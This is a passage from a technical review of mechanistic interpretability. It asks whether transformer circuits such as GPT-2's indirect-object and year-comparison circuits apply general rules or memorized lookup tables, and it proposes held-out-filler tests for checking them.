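Here u_i is the vector for input i, v_j is the vector for output j, and α_ij is the strength of the association between them. Multiplying W by the vector for "Mary" cancels the terms for every other input and leaves the outputs stored under "Mary". A vector at right angles to all the stored inputs gives zero. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) applies this description to the matrices of attention layers as well as MLPs.

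*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) contrasts an attention layer's short-term memory, which holds the current context, with an MLP's persistent memory. Retrieving a name from short-term memory is compatible with a role-general algorithm because the prompt supplies the name. But the matrices that compute an attention head's keys and values are as permanent as an MLP's weights, and they can also store a table of associations.

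Take the matrix W that determines what a head copies, and write e_i for the embedding of token i. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding. If we ignore normalization and later layers, a head that attends only to token i therefore adds e_jᵀ W e_i to the logit of token j. One way to make such a head copy is to store an entry for each token in some set S:

W = Σ e_i e_iᵀ, summed over the tokens in S.

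This matrix returns e_i for a token in S and zero for any other token. The alternative is W = bI, where I is the identity matrix. It multiplies every vector by b, so only b has to be learned, and it works on tokens that never appeared in training.

Some tasks need stored associations. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) reports that a one-layer transformer was less accurate on a synthetic association task when its value matrix was fixed to the identity than when the matrix was trained. Copying doesn't need stored associations, because the answer is already in the prompt.

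In the extreme case, a model can solve a task only by looking up answers in a table. In a post on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team defines pure memorization as a task in which earlier examples give no help with new ones beyond the base rates of the answers. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. The researchers argue that the only way to explain a pure lookup as a circuit is to write out the whole table. Any other circuit explanation would need meaningful intermediate results, which are properties that many examples share and that bear on the answer. A model could use such properties to make informed guesses about new examples, so the task would no longer be pure memorization.

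By this standard, the IOI circuit is not a pure lookup, because it has meaningful intermediate results, such as the position of the repeated name. At most, some of its steps could be lookups. Even for a single step, finding a table that fits would be little evidence of a lookup, since Google DeepMind's team points out that one can describe any neuron exactly as a table over a finite set of inputs, even in a network that generalizes. We also need to know whether a more general description fits, and the same question applies to the circuit that GPT-2 uses to compare years.

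### What the weights can show

In the coordinates of the residual stream, the matrix of an identity-like copier should have large, similar values along the diagonal and only noise elsewhere. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for this pattern in the matching step of induction heads. They multiplied the matrix the second head uses to compare positions by the matrix the first head uses to write its record of the previous token. If the product is roughly λI plus noise, the score for two vectors x and y is roughly λ xᵀy, which is high whenever they are similar, whatever token they represent.

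In a two-layer transformer trained to continue repeated sequences, this diagonal appeared abruptly at around step 2,000. At the same time, the model began to succeed on sequences with longer repeats and different token frequencies. Whether models learned the rule depended on the diversity of the training data. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740, models failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools they could memorize the segments instead. The test sequences used the same 64 tokens as the training sequences, though, so success on them does not show that the rule would extend to unseen tokens.

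Song and colleagues found similar diagonals in pretrained models, including GPT-2, and evidence that many heads read and write through one shared subspace. Removing 50 dimensions from the attention calculations of a quarter of GPT-2's heads sharply reduced its accuracy at copying, while keeping only those 50 did much less harm. A head that works through such a subspace doesn't need an entry for each token, but the token's vector must have a distinguishable component there.

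Copying scores for ordinary tokens cannot distinguish a head that stores an entry for every trained token from one that copies any input, because both give each token a high score for itself. The two differ only in directions that no trained token occupies, and a real model may have few of these. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so an entry for one token also affects others. If a head had entries for thousands of tokens whose embeddings were spread evenly through the space, the sum of those entries would be close to a multiple of the identity, and the head would copy new tokens too. If the embeddings were spread less evenly, the head would copy some tokens better than others, so the difference between a table and a general copier would be one of degree.

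One experiment on pretrained models seems to favor lookup. Song and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest induction heads in several models, and accuracy on ordinary IOI prompts hardly changed. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, disabling these heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling random ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorized facts for ordinary prompts, but memorized facts could not determine which of two names is the answer. More plausibly, the models have additional mechanisms that work better for names than for symbols. These mechanisms could be lookups or could apply to first names in general.

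### Marcus's argument about training

A transformer could contain a general copier, but training will not necessarily produce one. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the most popular neural networks of the time could not learn to apply a relationship to arbitrary new items. He was disputing the view that such networks could explain human thought without any rules that operate on variables.

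Marcus's argument depends on what he called the training space. If each input is described as a list of binary features, an input lies inside this space when each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. Marcus accepted that networks often generalize inside the training space, but argued that they do not generalize outside it as people do.

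In one simulation, Marcus trained a network to copy strings of ten binary digits, using only even numbers, so the final digit was always 0. When the input was all ones, the network returned ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate or adding hidden units and layers made no difference. In informal tests with a shorter version of the problem, people consistently copied the final 1. In another simulation, he trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". It sometimes predicted "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes predicted no word strongly.

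The explanation lies in how gradient descent changes the weights that lead to an output unit. For the connection from unit a to output unit j, the change is

Δw = η · x_a · (t_j − o_j) · o_j(1 − o_j),

where η is the learning rate, x_a the activation of unit a, o_j the output and t_j its target. If a is an input unit that is always off during training, x_a is 0 and its connections never change. The formula also contains nothing about any other output unit, so learning to answer "rose" does nothing for the weights that lead to "blicket". Marcus concluded that a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

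Marcus found that a network's familiarity with an item from one function did not carry over to another. He first trained the network to copy all ten digits, then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It did not extend reversal to odd numbers, even though it had already learned to copy a final 1. A language model has encountered almost every ordinary word in training, but if the same held for language models, even a common word could be new to the role that a circuit handles.

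Marcus accepted that some neural networks can generalize to fillers they have not seen. A single connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, and he noted that networks with built-in variables and operations on them generalize readily. He regarded these networks as implementations of symbol manipulation rather than alternatives to it. A transformer has some of this structure, since it applies the same matrices at every position and can move a vector from one position to another. An attention head that copies vectors nearly unchanged resembles his single connection, extended to many dimensions. This leaves open whether gradient descent produces such a head.

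### Unseen symbols in transformers

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical answer to Marcus. They studied template tasks, in which a template such as αα or αβ stands for all the strings made by replacing its Greek letters with different symbols. If αα has the label +1 and αβ the label −1, a model trained on AA and AB must label CC and CD correctly, although C and D did not appear in training.

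They proved that Marcus was right about networks made only of fully connected layers, which fail on unseen symbols however much training data they get. CC shares no symbol with AA or AB, so such a network has no basis for grouping it with one rather than the other. Attention, by contrast, compares positions within a string. The first symbol matches the second in both AA and CC, and a transformer can base its answer on that match.

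Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a transformer's error on any string that fits one of the templates is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is part of the allowed chance of failure, C is a constant and ρ measures diversity. If the most common filler appears in 1% of a template's examples, ρ is at most 100. Adding examples with the same mix of fillers reduces the first term but not the second, so the guarantee requires many different fillers as well as a lot of data.

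The theorem's other conditions are far from ordinary practice. The theorem covers a finite set of templates, no two of which fit the same string. The model has one layer and is, in effect, infinitely wide. Training changes only the final layer and leaves everything before it at random values. The answer is a number, so the model never has to produce an unseen symbol.

When the answer is itself a symbol, the result reverses. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest such task, outputting the input token, in a model with only an attention layer. They proved that early training barely improves performance on unseen tokens if the embedding dimension is large. Each training token x adds roughly a multiple of e_x e_xᵀ to the copying matrix, and the embedding of an unseen token is nearly orthogonal to the embeddings of the training tokens. Gradient descent therefore begins by storing a separate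 entry for each token it trains on. Adding a trainable term bI to the matrix solves the problem, because training on any token then strengthens the copying of all tokens.

This analysis covers only the start of training, so it may not apply to pretrained models. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some heads in pretrained GPT-2 already have strong diagonals like the ones they proposed to add. The pretrained model also learned a template task better than a randomly initialized model did, which they tentatively attribute to those diagonals.

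A circuit can also treat one role generally and look up the filler of another. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) analyzed sequences in which a trigger word precedes an output word and occurs again at the end, where the model must repeat the output word. They gave the model an identity matrix for copying and a matching matrix with one entry per trigger, and training adjusts only the strengths of those entries. After t steps with learning rate η and a vocabulary of N words, the model assigns a correct output word unseen in training a probability of at least e^(ηt)/(e^(ηt) + N − 1), which approaches 1 as t grows. But a new trigger would have no entry in the matching matrix. In a noisy version of the task, the feed-forward layer also stores an association from the trigger to a generic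 next word, much as "the" often follows "to".

The guarantee depends on imposing this form in advance. In experiments with five triggers and four output words, several models whose matrices could change freely learned the training task perfectly, but none generalized to unseen output words. Fixing the copying matrix to the identity did not produce generalization if the matching matrix remained free. A likely reason is that the four output words occurred only after triggers, so a head could find the answer by looking for those words and ignoring the trigger. Text in which the same words fill many roles would offer fewer shortcuts of this kind.

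In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) showed that a model may fail on new tokens even when it has a suitable copying mechanism. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B; A; is B true?", using between 150 and 9,600 symbols and holding out 100 more. Ordinary transformers failed when even one symbol was new, because they had learned never to output it. Special heads that directly copy the input embeddings fixed this if training used enough symbols. But models with these heads still failed when every symbol in a problem was new, however many symbols they had trained on.

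The cause was at least partly in the tokens' vectors. In this architecture the same vectors serve as embeddings and unembeddings, and those of unused tokens drift together during training. Lazić and colleagues proved, for a simpler optimizer than the one they used, that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p.

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero; η is the learning rate; r is an upper limit on the length of the model's final vectors; and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns not to predict these tokens, p approaches 0 and the factor falls below 1. The vectors end up nearly identical, so the model can hardly distinguish one new symbol from another.

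When Lazić and colleagues instead froze all the embeddings at their random starting values, the models generalized to problems made entirely of new symbols. The rule they learned could therefore be general even though untrained tokens were unsuitable inputs for it. Google's Gemma 3 models show a similar effect. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the embeddings of the 99 unused tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Failure on an untrained token is thus poor evidence that a circuit is a lookup table.

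### Memorized answers that depend on the rule

A single computation can also use both a rule and a lookup table. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the boss of the boss of Adam?", which require the model to identify an intermediate person first. In both tasks, 5% of the training answers were deliberately wrong, and the models could fit those answers only by memorizing them.

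By step 4,000, the addition model's accuracy on the corrupted problems was close to 100%, even though it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000, it began to give the memorized wrong answers instead, while still solving new problems correctly.

The model still computed the sums. Du and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see which first digit the model favored. After the third of four layers, it favored the correct digit for about 50% of the corrupted problems and the memorized one for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

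In the second task, retrieval depended on the general computation. When Du and colleagues erased the linearly readable information about the intermediate person from the residual stream, the probability of the memorized wrong answer fell substantially, though less than the probability of correct answers to new questions. A table that mapped each question directly to its wrong answer would not use that information. Disabling the heads that carry parts of the question also did less damage to memorized answers than to computed ones. Du and colleagues conclude that the models retrieved each memorized answer using several parts of the input and intermediate results, rather than a single key.

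In the addition model, memorization involved small changes to neurons that already helped with ordinary sums. For 3536 + 4028, the model had memorized the wrong answer 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron normally responds when the sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterward, while its broader activation pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations of whole MLP layers sharply weakened the memorized answers but barely affected new problems.

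In the two-cue models of Bayat Makou and colleagues, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorized pair relied on separate components. In the models of Du and colleagues, the components for following the rule and recalling memorized answers overlapped. Role-general intermediate results, such as the position signal in the IOI circuit, therefore do not prove that the final answer comes from a rule, because a stored association can use the same results. A stored answer for one familiar item also does not show that the model lacks a rule for others. It is unclear how often such overlap occurs in pretrained language models. The models of Du and colleagues were small and had to memorize whole problems whose answers contradicted the rule, whereas a stored association with a name might agree with the rule and be much harder to detect.

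## A position between the two: how GPT-2 compares years

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, which gives a plausible end year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the circuit behind this behavior and placed it between memorization and generalization. Attention heads fetch the start year, much as other heads fetch names in IOI. The MLPs then process that year in a step that could be either a calculation or a table lookup.

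The renaming test needs to change for this task because the order of the numbers matters. Swapping 32 with 57 throughout a prompt shouldn't simply swap the answers. A natural replacement is to shift the start year. If it moves up by k, the end years to which the model assigns higher probability should also move up by k, at least until they reach the end of the century.

### The task and the circuit

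Hanna and colleagues built their prompts from the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where any two-digit number above YY is a correct completion. They used 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "siege", "marriage" and "voyage". XX ranged from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98, but they describe the pool for their main evaluation as 768 years between 1000 and 1899.

GPT-2's tokenizer encodes common years, such as "1700" and those of the 20th century, as single tokens and splits rarer years into two, such as "1732" into "17" and "32". In ordinary text, GPT-2 therefore never has to predict "00" after "17". Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. Excluding single-token years removed the most common years, which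 a model has had the most opportunity to memorize facts about.

Their main score is the probability difference,

Σ p(y) over y > YY, minus Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY,

which runs from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. Its probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and fall again 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

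To find the circuit, they used path patching with corrupt prompts in which YY was 01. When patched, a component that normally boosts years after 32 instead boosts years after 01, which makes wrong answers more likely. Working backward from the logits, they identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to YY and copy it, raising its score more than that of any other token, although YY would be a wrong answer. The MLPs make the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after YY, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

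When Hanna and colleagues gave the corrupt prompts to everything outside the circuit, the probability difference was still 72.7%. When they corrupted only the circuit, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. These scores are averages, so results on individual prompts can be much worse.

### Neurons with fixed output patterns

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. In terms of logits, neuron i contributes

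a_i(x) · w_i(y)

to end year y when the start year is x. The pattern w_i comes from the neuron's stored output vector, so it is the same for every prompt. The activation a_i can strengthen or weaken the pattern, but can't move it along the range of years. A correct cutoff has to move, since it lies between 32 and 33 for one prompt and between 57 and 58 for another. No single neuron can therefore compute greater-than for every start year.

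Hanna and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and found that most had almost no effect on the task. Those that mattered had varied patterns. The fourth most important neuron favors later years by about the same amount whatever the start year. The third contributes almost nothing for start years between about 10 and 50, but has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers the scores of all end years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century. Together, the ten most important neurons produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

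This finding rules out a single greater-than neuron, but it leaves open what kind of function the sum computes.

### One neuron per year, or two for all of them

From here on, x and y stand for the last two digits of the start and end years. The simplest lookup table has 97 neurons, one for each start year from 02 to 98. The neuron for 32 has activation 1 when x is 32 and 0 otherwise, and its output weights raise the logits of the years from 33 to 99. Each neuron's output weights are fixed, but the cutoff is always correct because each start year activates a different neuron.

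An alternative treats the years as points on a line and needs only two neurons. The first has activation 2(x + c), where c is a typical duration, and an output weight of y for each end year. The second always has activation 1, and its output weights are −y². Together they give end year y the logit

2(x + c)y − y² = (x + c)² − (y − (x + c))².

The term (x + c)² is the same for every end year, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The other term is zero when y = x + c and negative otherwise, so the logit peaks at x + c for any start year. With c = 10, the peak is at 42 for a start year of 32 and at 67 for a start year of 57. When the start year is 32, the years from 33 to 51 score higher than 32 itself does, and the years before 32 score lower.

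Both patterns are also fixed in this mechanism. One neuron always favors later years, and the other penalizes them at an increasing rate. A later start year strengthens the first neuron, which shifts the point where the two effects balance. This toy mechanism captures a preference for plausible durations, but GPT-2's sharp cutoff just after the start year would require more neurons.

The two mechanisms can give identical answers to every prompt in the dataset, since one could choose the table's output weights to reproduce the same curve for each start year. The template yields 92,160 prompts from 120 nouns and 768 years, but only 97 values of x. Start years that were absent during training can therefore distinguish the mechanisms, but new nouns and centuries can't.

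Suppose 45 never appeared as a start year in a model's training data, but appeared often enough elsewhere for the model to represent it as between 44 and 46. The table would have no neuron for 45, so it would favor no end year, while the two ordinal neurons would produce a peak at 55.

One missing year might not be enough, because real neurons could respond to ranges. A neuron for start years in the forties could learn from the other nine and still respond to 45. It would take a gap wider than the ranges, such as 40 to 69, to reveal that the model depends on them. For a start year near the middle of each gap, the predictions are:

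| Start years missing from training | One neuron per year | Neurons for ten-year ranges | Two ordinal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | Roughly correct | Correct |
| 45 | No preference | Roughly correct | Correct |
| 40 to 69 | No preference | No preference | Correct |

Nobody can run this test on GPT-2, because its training text almost certainly included every two-digit number as the start of some span. The test requires training a new model on text without those start years.

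Two-digit numbers also form a closed category with only 100 members, so a lookup table could cover them all. GPT-2's success on the whole category is therefore little evidence against a lookup. Success on every new first name would be stronger evidence, because names are an open category and a list is unlikely to cover them.

### Ordered representations

A neuron's activation can grow steadily with x only if its input encodes the size of the year. Hanna and colleagues looked for such an input with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When projected onto the top two directions, the inputs to the MLPs lie along a curve in order of start year. The outputs of one head in the circuit have the same order, while those of a head outside the circuit do not. Much of this order already appears in the token embeddings, although 02 to 09 form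 a separate cluster.

Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model uses this order. Ablating the directions they had found changed performance little. They then used LEACE to erase all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, a small loss compared with the effect of corrupting the whole circuit.

The erasure result is evidence against a mechanism that relies only on reading the year's size along a line, as the two ordinal neurons do. A table could more easily keep working after the erasure, since it only requires the years to remain distinguishable. But the result doesn't establish that there is a table, because information about the year's size may have remained in a nonlinear form or reached the MLPs by another route. The loss of 17 percentage points also suggests that the linear information contributes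 something.

### Prompts where the circuit should and shouldn't work

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether the circuit works in other contexts. They ran GPT-2 on three new kinds of prompts and ablated everything outside the original circuit:

- On "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", the circuit kept 98.8% of the full model's performance.
- On "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", it kept 88.9%.
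- On the rising sequence "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", it kept 67.8%. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads increased this to 90.3%.

The circuit therefore doesn't depend on the word "lasted", or even on the numbers being years. But all three kinds of prompts put the same two-digit tokens in new contexts, so a lookup table would pass these tests as easily as a calculation.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit on prompts where it leads to wrong answers. In "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be smaller than YY. The same is true of "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", because years BC count down. GPT-2 predicts larger numbers in both cases. In path-patching experiments, impairing the circuit's components improved the model's answers.

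GPT-2 also fails to use the circuit on some prompts where it would help. After "17YY is smaller than 17", the model always repeats YY and relies on a different set of heads and MLPs. It does badly on falling sequences and on sequences with a constant step, such as "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17".

These errors show that the circuit doesn't track the role "start year", because the number it fetches in the reversed prompt is an end year. A closer description of the role might be "the first number in a span", whichever way the span runs. As with IOI prompts in which both names repeat, the errors are not evidence of a lookup, because both the table and the ordinal neurons would make them if they received the same number from the heads.

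Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit could be a lookup table, with MLPs that have memorized which years are greater than YY. They give two reasons to doubt that it is a general mathematical mechanism. They could not show that the ordered representations matter, and GPT-2 can't handle related operations such as less-than. The second reason is weaker evidence, since a model could have a general mechanism for one operation but not for another. But GPT-2 recognizes many contexts that call for a larger number, finds the relevant number and sends it to dedicated components. Even if the last step is a lookup, the model does more than recall whole sentences. Copying might also fall between a general algorithm and a lookup if it works for every token but better for common ones.

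### Features for ranges of years

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) later examined MLP 10 more closely in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few hidden units active at a time. These hidden units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the MLP's own neurons.

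They ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit value of YY, and picked out the features whose activations varied most. These features got information about the start year mainly through head 1 of layer 9, which Hanna and colleagues had also found important. Each of the three most variable features responded most strongly to start years in a certain range, raising the scores of later years and lowering those of earlier ones.

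Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that MLP 10 may approximately work this way, with a small set of features that each cover a range of years. This would be a coarse table, like the ten-year neurons above. A single feature can't locate the cutoff exactly, because its output pattern is the same for every start year in its range, but several overlapping features could locate it more precisely.

A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more of MLP 10's own neurons to reach the same level. However, adding the 24th most variable feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

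The ranges might also come partly from how transcoders are trained. A single feature that grew steadily with the start year would be active on nearly every prompt. Training penalizes having many active features, so it favors splitting that quantity into features that are each active only for a range of years.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives more reason to be careful with transcoder features in general. They examined 13 transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, around half of the feature activations came from features that nearly duplicated single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original MLP responds to small changes in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test GPT-2. But if Dunefsky and colleagues' best features had been near-copies of neurons,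 a similar number of neurons should have worked about as well, so at least some of the range features are probably of the less reliable kind.

### Rechecks in GPT-2 and a smaller copy

The route that carries the start year to the MLPs has held up better than any account of what the MLPs do with it. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked four claims by Hanna and colleagues about which components feed which, using a method that traces contributions backward through a single run without patching. For each claim, at least one of the named components ranked among the four largest contributors after Chen and colleagues excluded the first layer, which contributes heavily to everything. The agreement is weaker for individual components. Of the six heads said to feed MLP 8, one ranked second and another 31st out of 60.

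"Lookup" in their title refers to the key-value form that attention and MLPs share, which is broader than a table of years. The two ordinal neurons also have this form, so the word isn't evidence for the lookup view.

*Beyond Components* (2025) breaks the attention calculation of individual heads into simpler directions. In head 1 of layer 9, several directions contribute to attention on the last two digits of the start year, so even the fetching step involves more than one operation.

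In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small, kept 87.7% of the larger model's performance on the year task. But it chose the right name in only 35.2% of IOI prompts, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2. A head in DistilGPT-2's fifth layer had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 of GPT-2's tenth layer (layer 9, counting from zero), with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this a comparison head, but in Hanna and colleagues' account it only delivers the year to the MLPs. Distillation could pass on either a lookup table or a calculation.

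### Comparison in newer models

Other models don't necessarily share GPT-2's circuit. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed from each of three models the five attention heads that seemed most specific to the year task. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but by only 1 point in OLMo 1B and 5 points in OLMoE. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, the same MLP contributes to comparing years, comparing prices and making verbs agree with their subjects. The paper contrasts this with a narrow attention circuit in GPT-2, but that description fits poorly with Hanna and colleagues' evidence that GPT-2's MLPs do the comparing.

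The causal evidence about ordered representations that was missing for GPT-2 now exists for a larger model. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". One attention head copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream then contains approximately

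v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are fixed directions, and f₁ and f₂ describe how far each number extends along its direction. Moving the activations around the plane formed by v₁ and v₂ predictably changed the model's answer.

Next, some neurons in one MLP compare the numbers only within limited ranges, while others detect which range applies. Neurons in the following MLP combine these results into a comparison that works over the whole range. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 such neurons in total, and freezing them greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane. Neurons that respond to ranges, as the features in GPT-2's MLP 10 do, can therefore be one stage of a more general calculation.

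The comparison outputs a position in the prompt. When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60. The patch carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then fetched whatever number stood first. In this respect the mechanism is role-general. These experiments show that the directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are always necessary. They also used numbers at least 10 apart, so they are weak evidence about close comparisons.

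Newer models make systematic errors on a related task when the quantities being compared are close. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close.

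Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths that were nearly equal, the true difference on a logarithmic scale explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues conflict when the model compares 110 centimeters with 1.2 meters, because 110 is the larger numeral but the meter is the larger unit. Interventions on the model's activations also supported the view that it uses separate numeral and unit cues rather than first converting both lengths to the same unit. These cues don't require a stored answer for each pair of quantities, but they only approximate the correct rule. A mechanism can therefore fall between memorization and full generalization even if it applies to numbers the model has never compared before.

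## How to test a circuit on fillers it was not built from

A lookup over names can pass a test on new prompts that use the same names, so the analyst has to set aside some names before looking for the circuit.

### Splitting the list before the search

Suppose the analyst wants to test an IOI circuit and has 120 first names, all single tokens. The test has four steps:

1. Randomly divide the names into 80 for discovery, 20 for tuning and 20 for the final test.
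2. Find the circuit using prompts that contain only discovery names.
3. Use the tuning names to settle how many edges to keep, how to ablate the rest and what score counts as success. Change nothing after that.
4. Run the full model and the isolated circuit separately on prompts that contain only test names, and record both results for each name.

If the final prompts include familiar names, a circuit that only looks up those names could still pass the test. Suppose a circuit has an entry that raises the logit of "Mary" but no entry for "Zelda". It gets the answer right when Zelda gives Mary a drink, without having processed "Zelda" at all, but fails when Mary gives Zelda a drink. Prompts with one new name are useful as an extra condition, but the new name has to take each role in turn.

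The corrupt prompts should not contain discovery names either. Resample ablation fills the rest of the network with activations from these prompts, so the test would measure a mixture of familiar and new fillers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupt prompts also partly define the task. For example, if the corrupt prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name. The kind of corruption should therefore stay the same from discovery to the final test.

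The benchmark uses this design. Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI prompts and divided them into a training set, a validation set and two test sets. One test set is private, and its names and objects do not occur in the public training or test data. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring and never see the private prompts, so they cannot adjust a circuit to fit them. An analyst working alone can see the test names. If the analyst repairs a circuit because it failed on some of those names, they have in effect been used for discovery, and the analyst needs a new list.

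Mueller and colleagues also avoid relying on a single cutoff for circuit size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combine the results into

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where C_k is a circuit with a proportion k of the edges and f is its faithfulness. A score of 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size. But half of this score comes from circuits with at least half of the edges, and only a tenth from those with fewer than 10%. A small circuit could fail badly on new names and hardly change the total, so an analyst who cares about a particular small circuit should report its result separately.

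### Four possible results

The full model and the circuit can each succeed or fail on the new fillers:

| Full model | Circuit | What follows about the model | What follows about the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | It can handle these fillers | It holds beyond the discovery list |
| Succeeds | Fails | It can handle these fillers | The circuit lacks something that these fillers need |
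| Fails | Succeeds | It can't reliably handle these fillers | The circuit does not describe what the model does with them |
| Fails | Fails | It can't reliably handle these fillers | The circuit may be faithful, but a rule said to cover these fillers is wrong |

If the full model succeeds but the circuit fails, the analyst can repeat the search on a new set of names and compare the two circuits to see whether the parts missing from the first carry out the same rule. Combining the two gives a larger circuit, which needs its own test on names that neither search used.

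A circuit may succeed where the whole model fails. The original IOI circuit came close to this when it outperformed GPT-2 small on prompts in which both names repeat. Something similar could happen with new names if components outside the circuit interfere with how the model processes them, since ablating those components would remove the interference.

If the model and the circuit both fail, the analyst should check whether they fail on the same names. Suppose the model chooses the wrong person for five of the 20 test names. A circuit that fails on only those five predicts the model's behavior well, while one that fails on five other names has the same accuracy but makes its errors for a different reason.

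The definition of success affects which row a result falls in. When Mueller and colleagues had full models complete their public IOI test prompts freely, GPT-2 small gave the right name 92% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B only 71%. A model can fail this test by continuing with some other word, even if it prefers the right name to the wrong one. Comparing only the two names is a better test of whether the model has confused the two people.

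The usual faithfulness score can also mislead when the model does poorly, because it divides by the model's own performance. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on discovery names and 0.2 on new ones, while the circuit's is 3.0 on discovery names and 0.4 on new ones. If the fully ablated model scores 0 in both cases, faithfulness rises from 0.86 to 2.0, even though the circuit has lost most of its preference for the right name. The raw logit differences show this drop, so analysts should report them alongside the ratio.

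### Three strengths of "held out"

The weakest kind of held-out filler is absent only from the data used to discover the circuit, like the new names in most IOI studies of pretrained models.

A stronger kind of held-out filler is a word absent from the data used in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. If the model handles such a word, it has extended what it learned about the task beyond the words in the fine-tuning data. The strongest kind appears nowhere in the model's training data, which usually requires an invented word or a model trained from scratch on controlled text.

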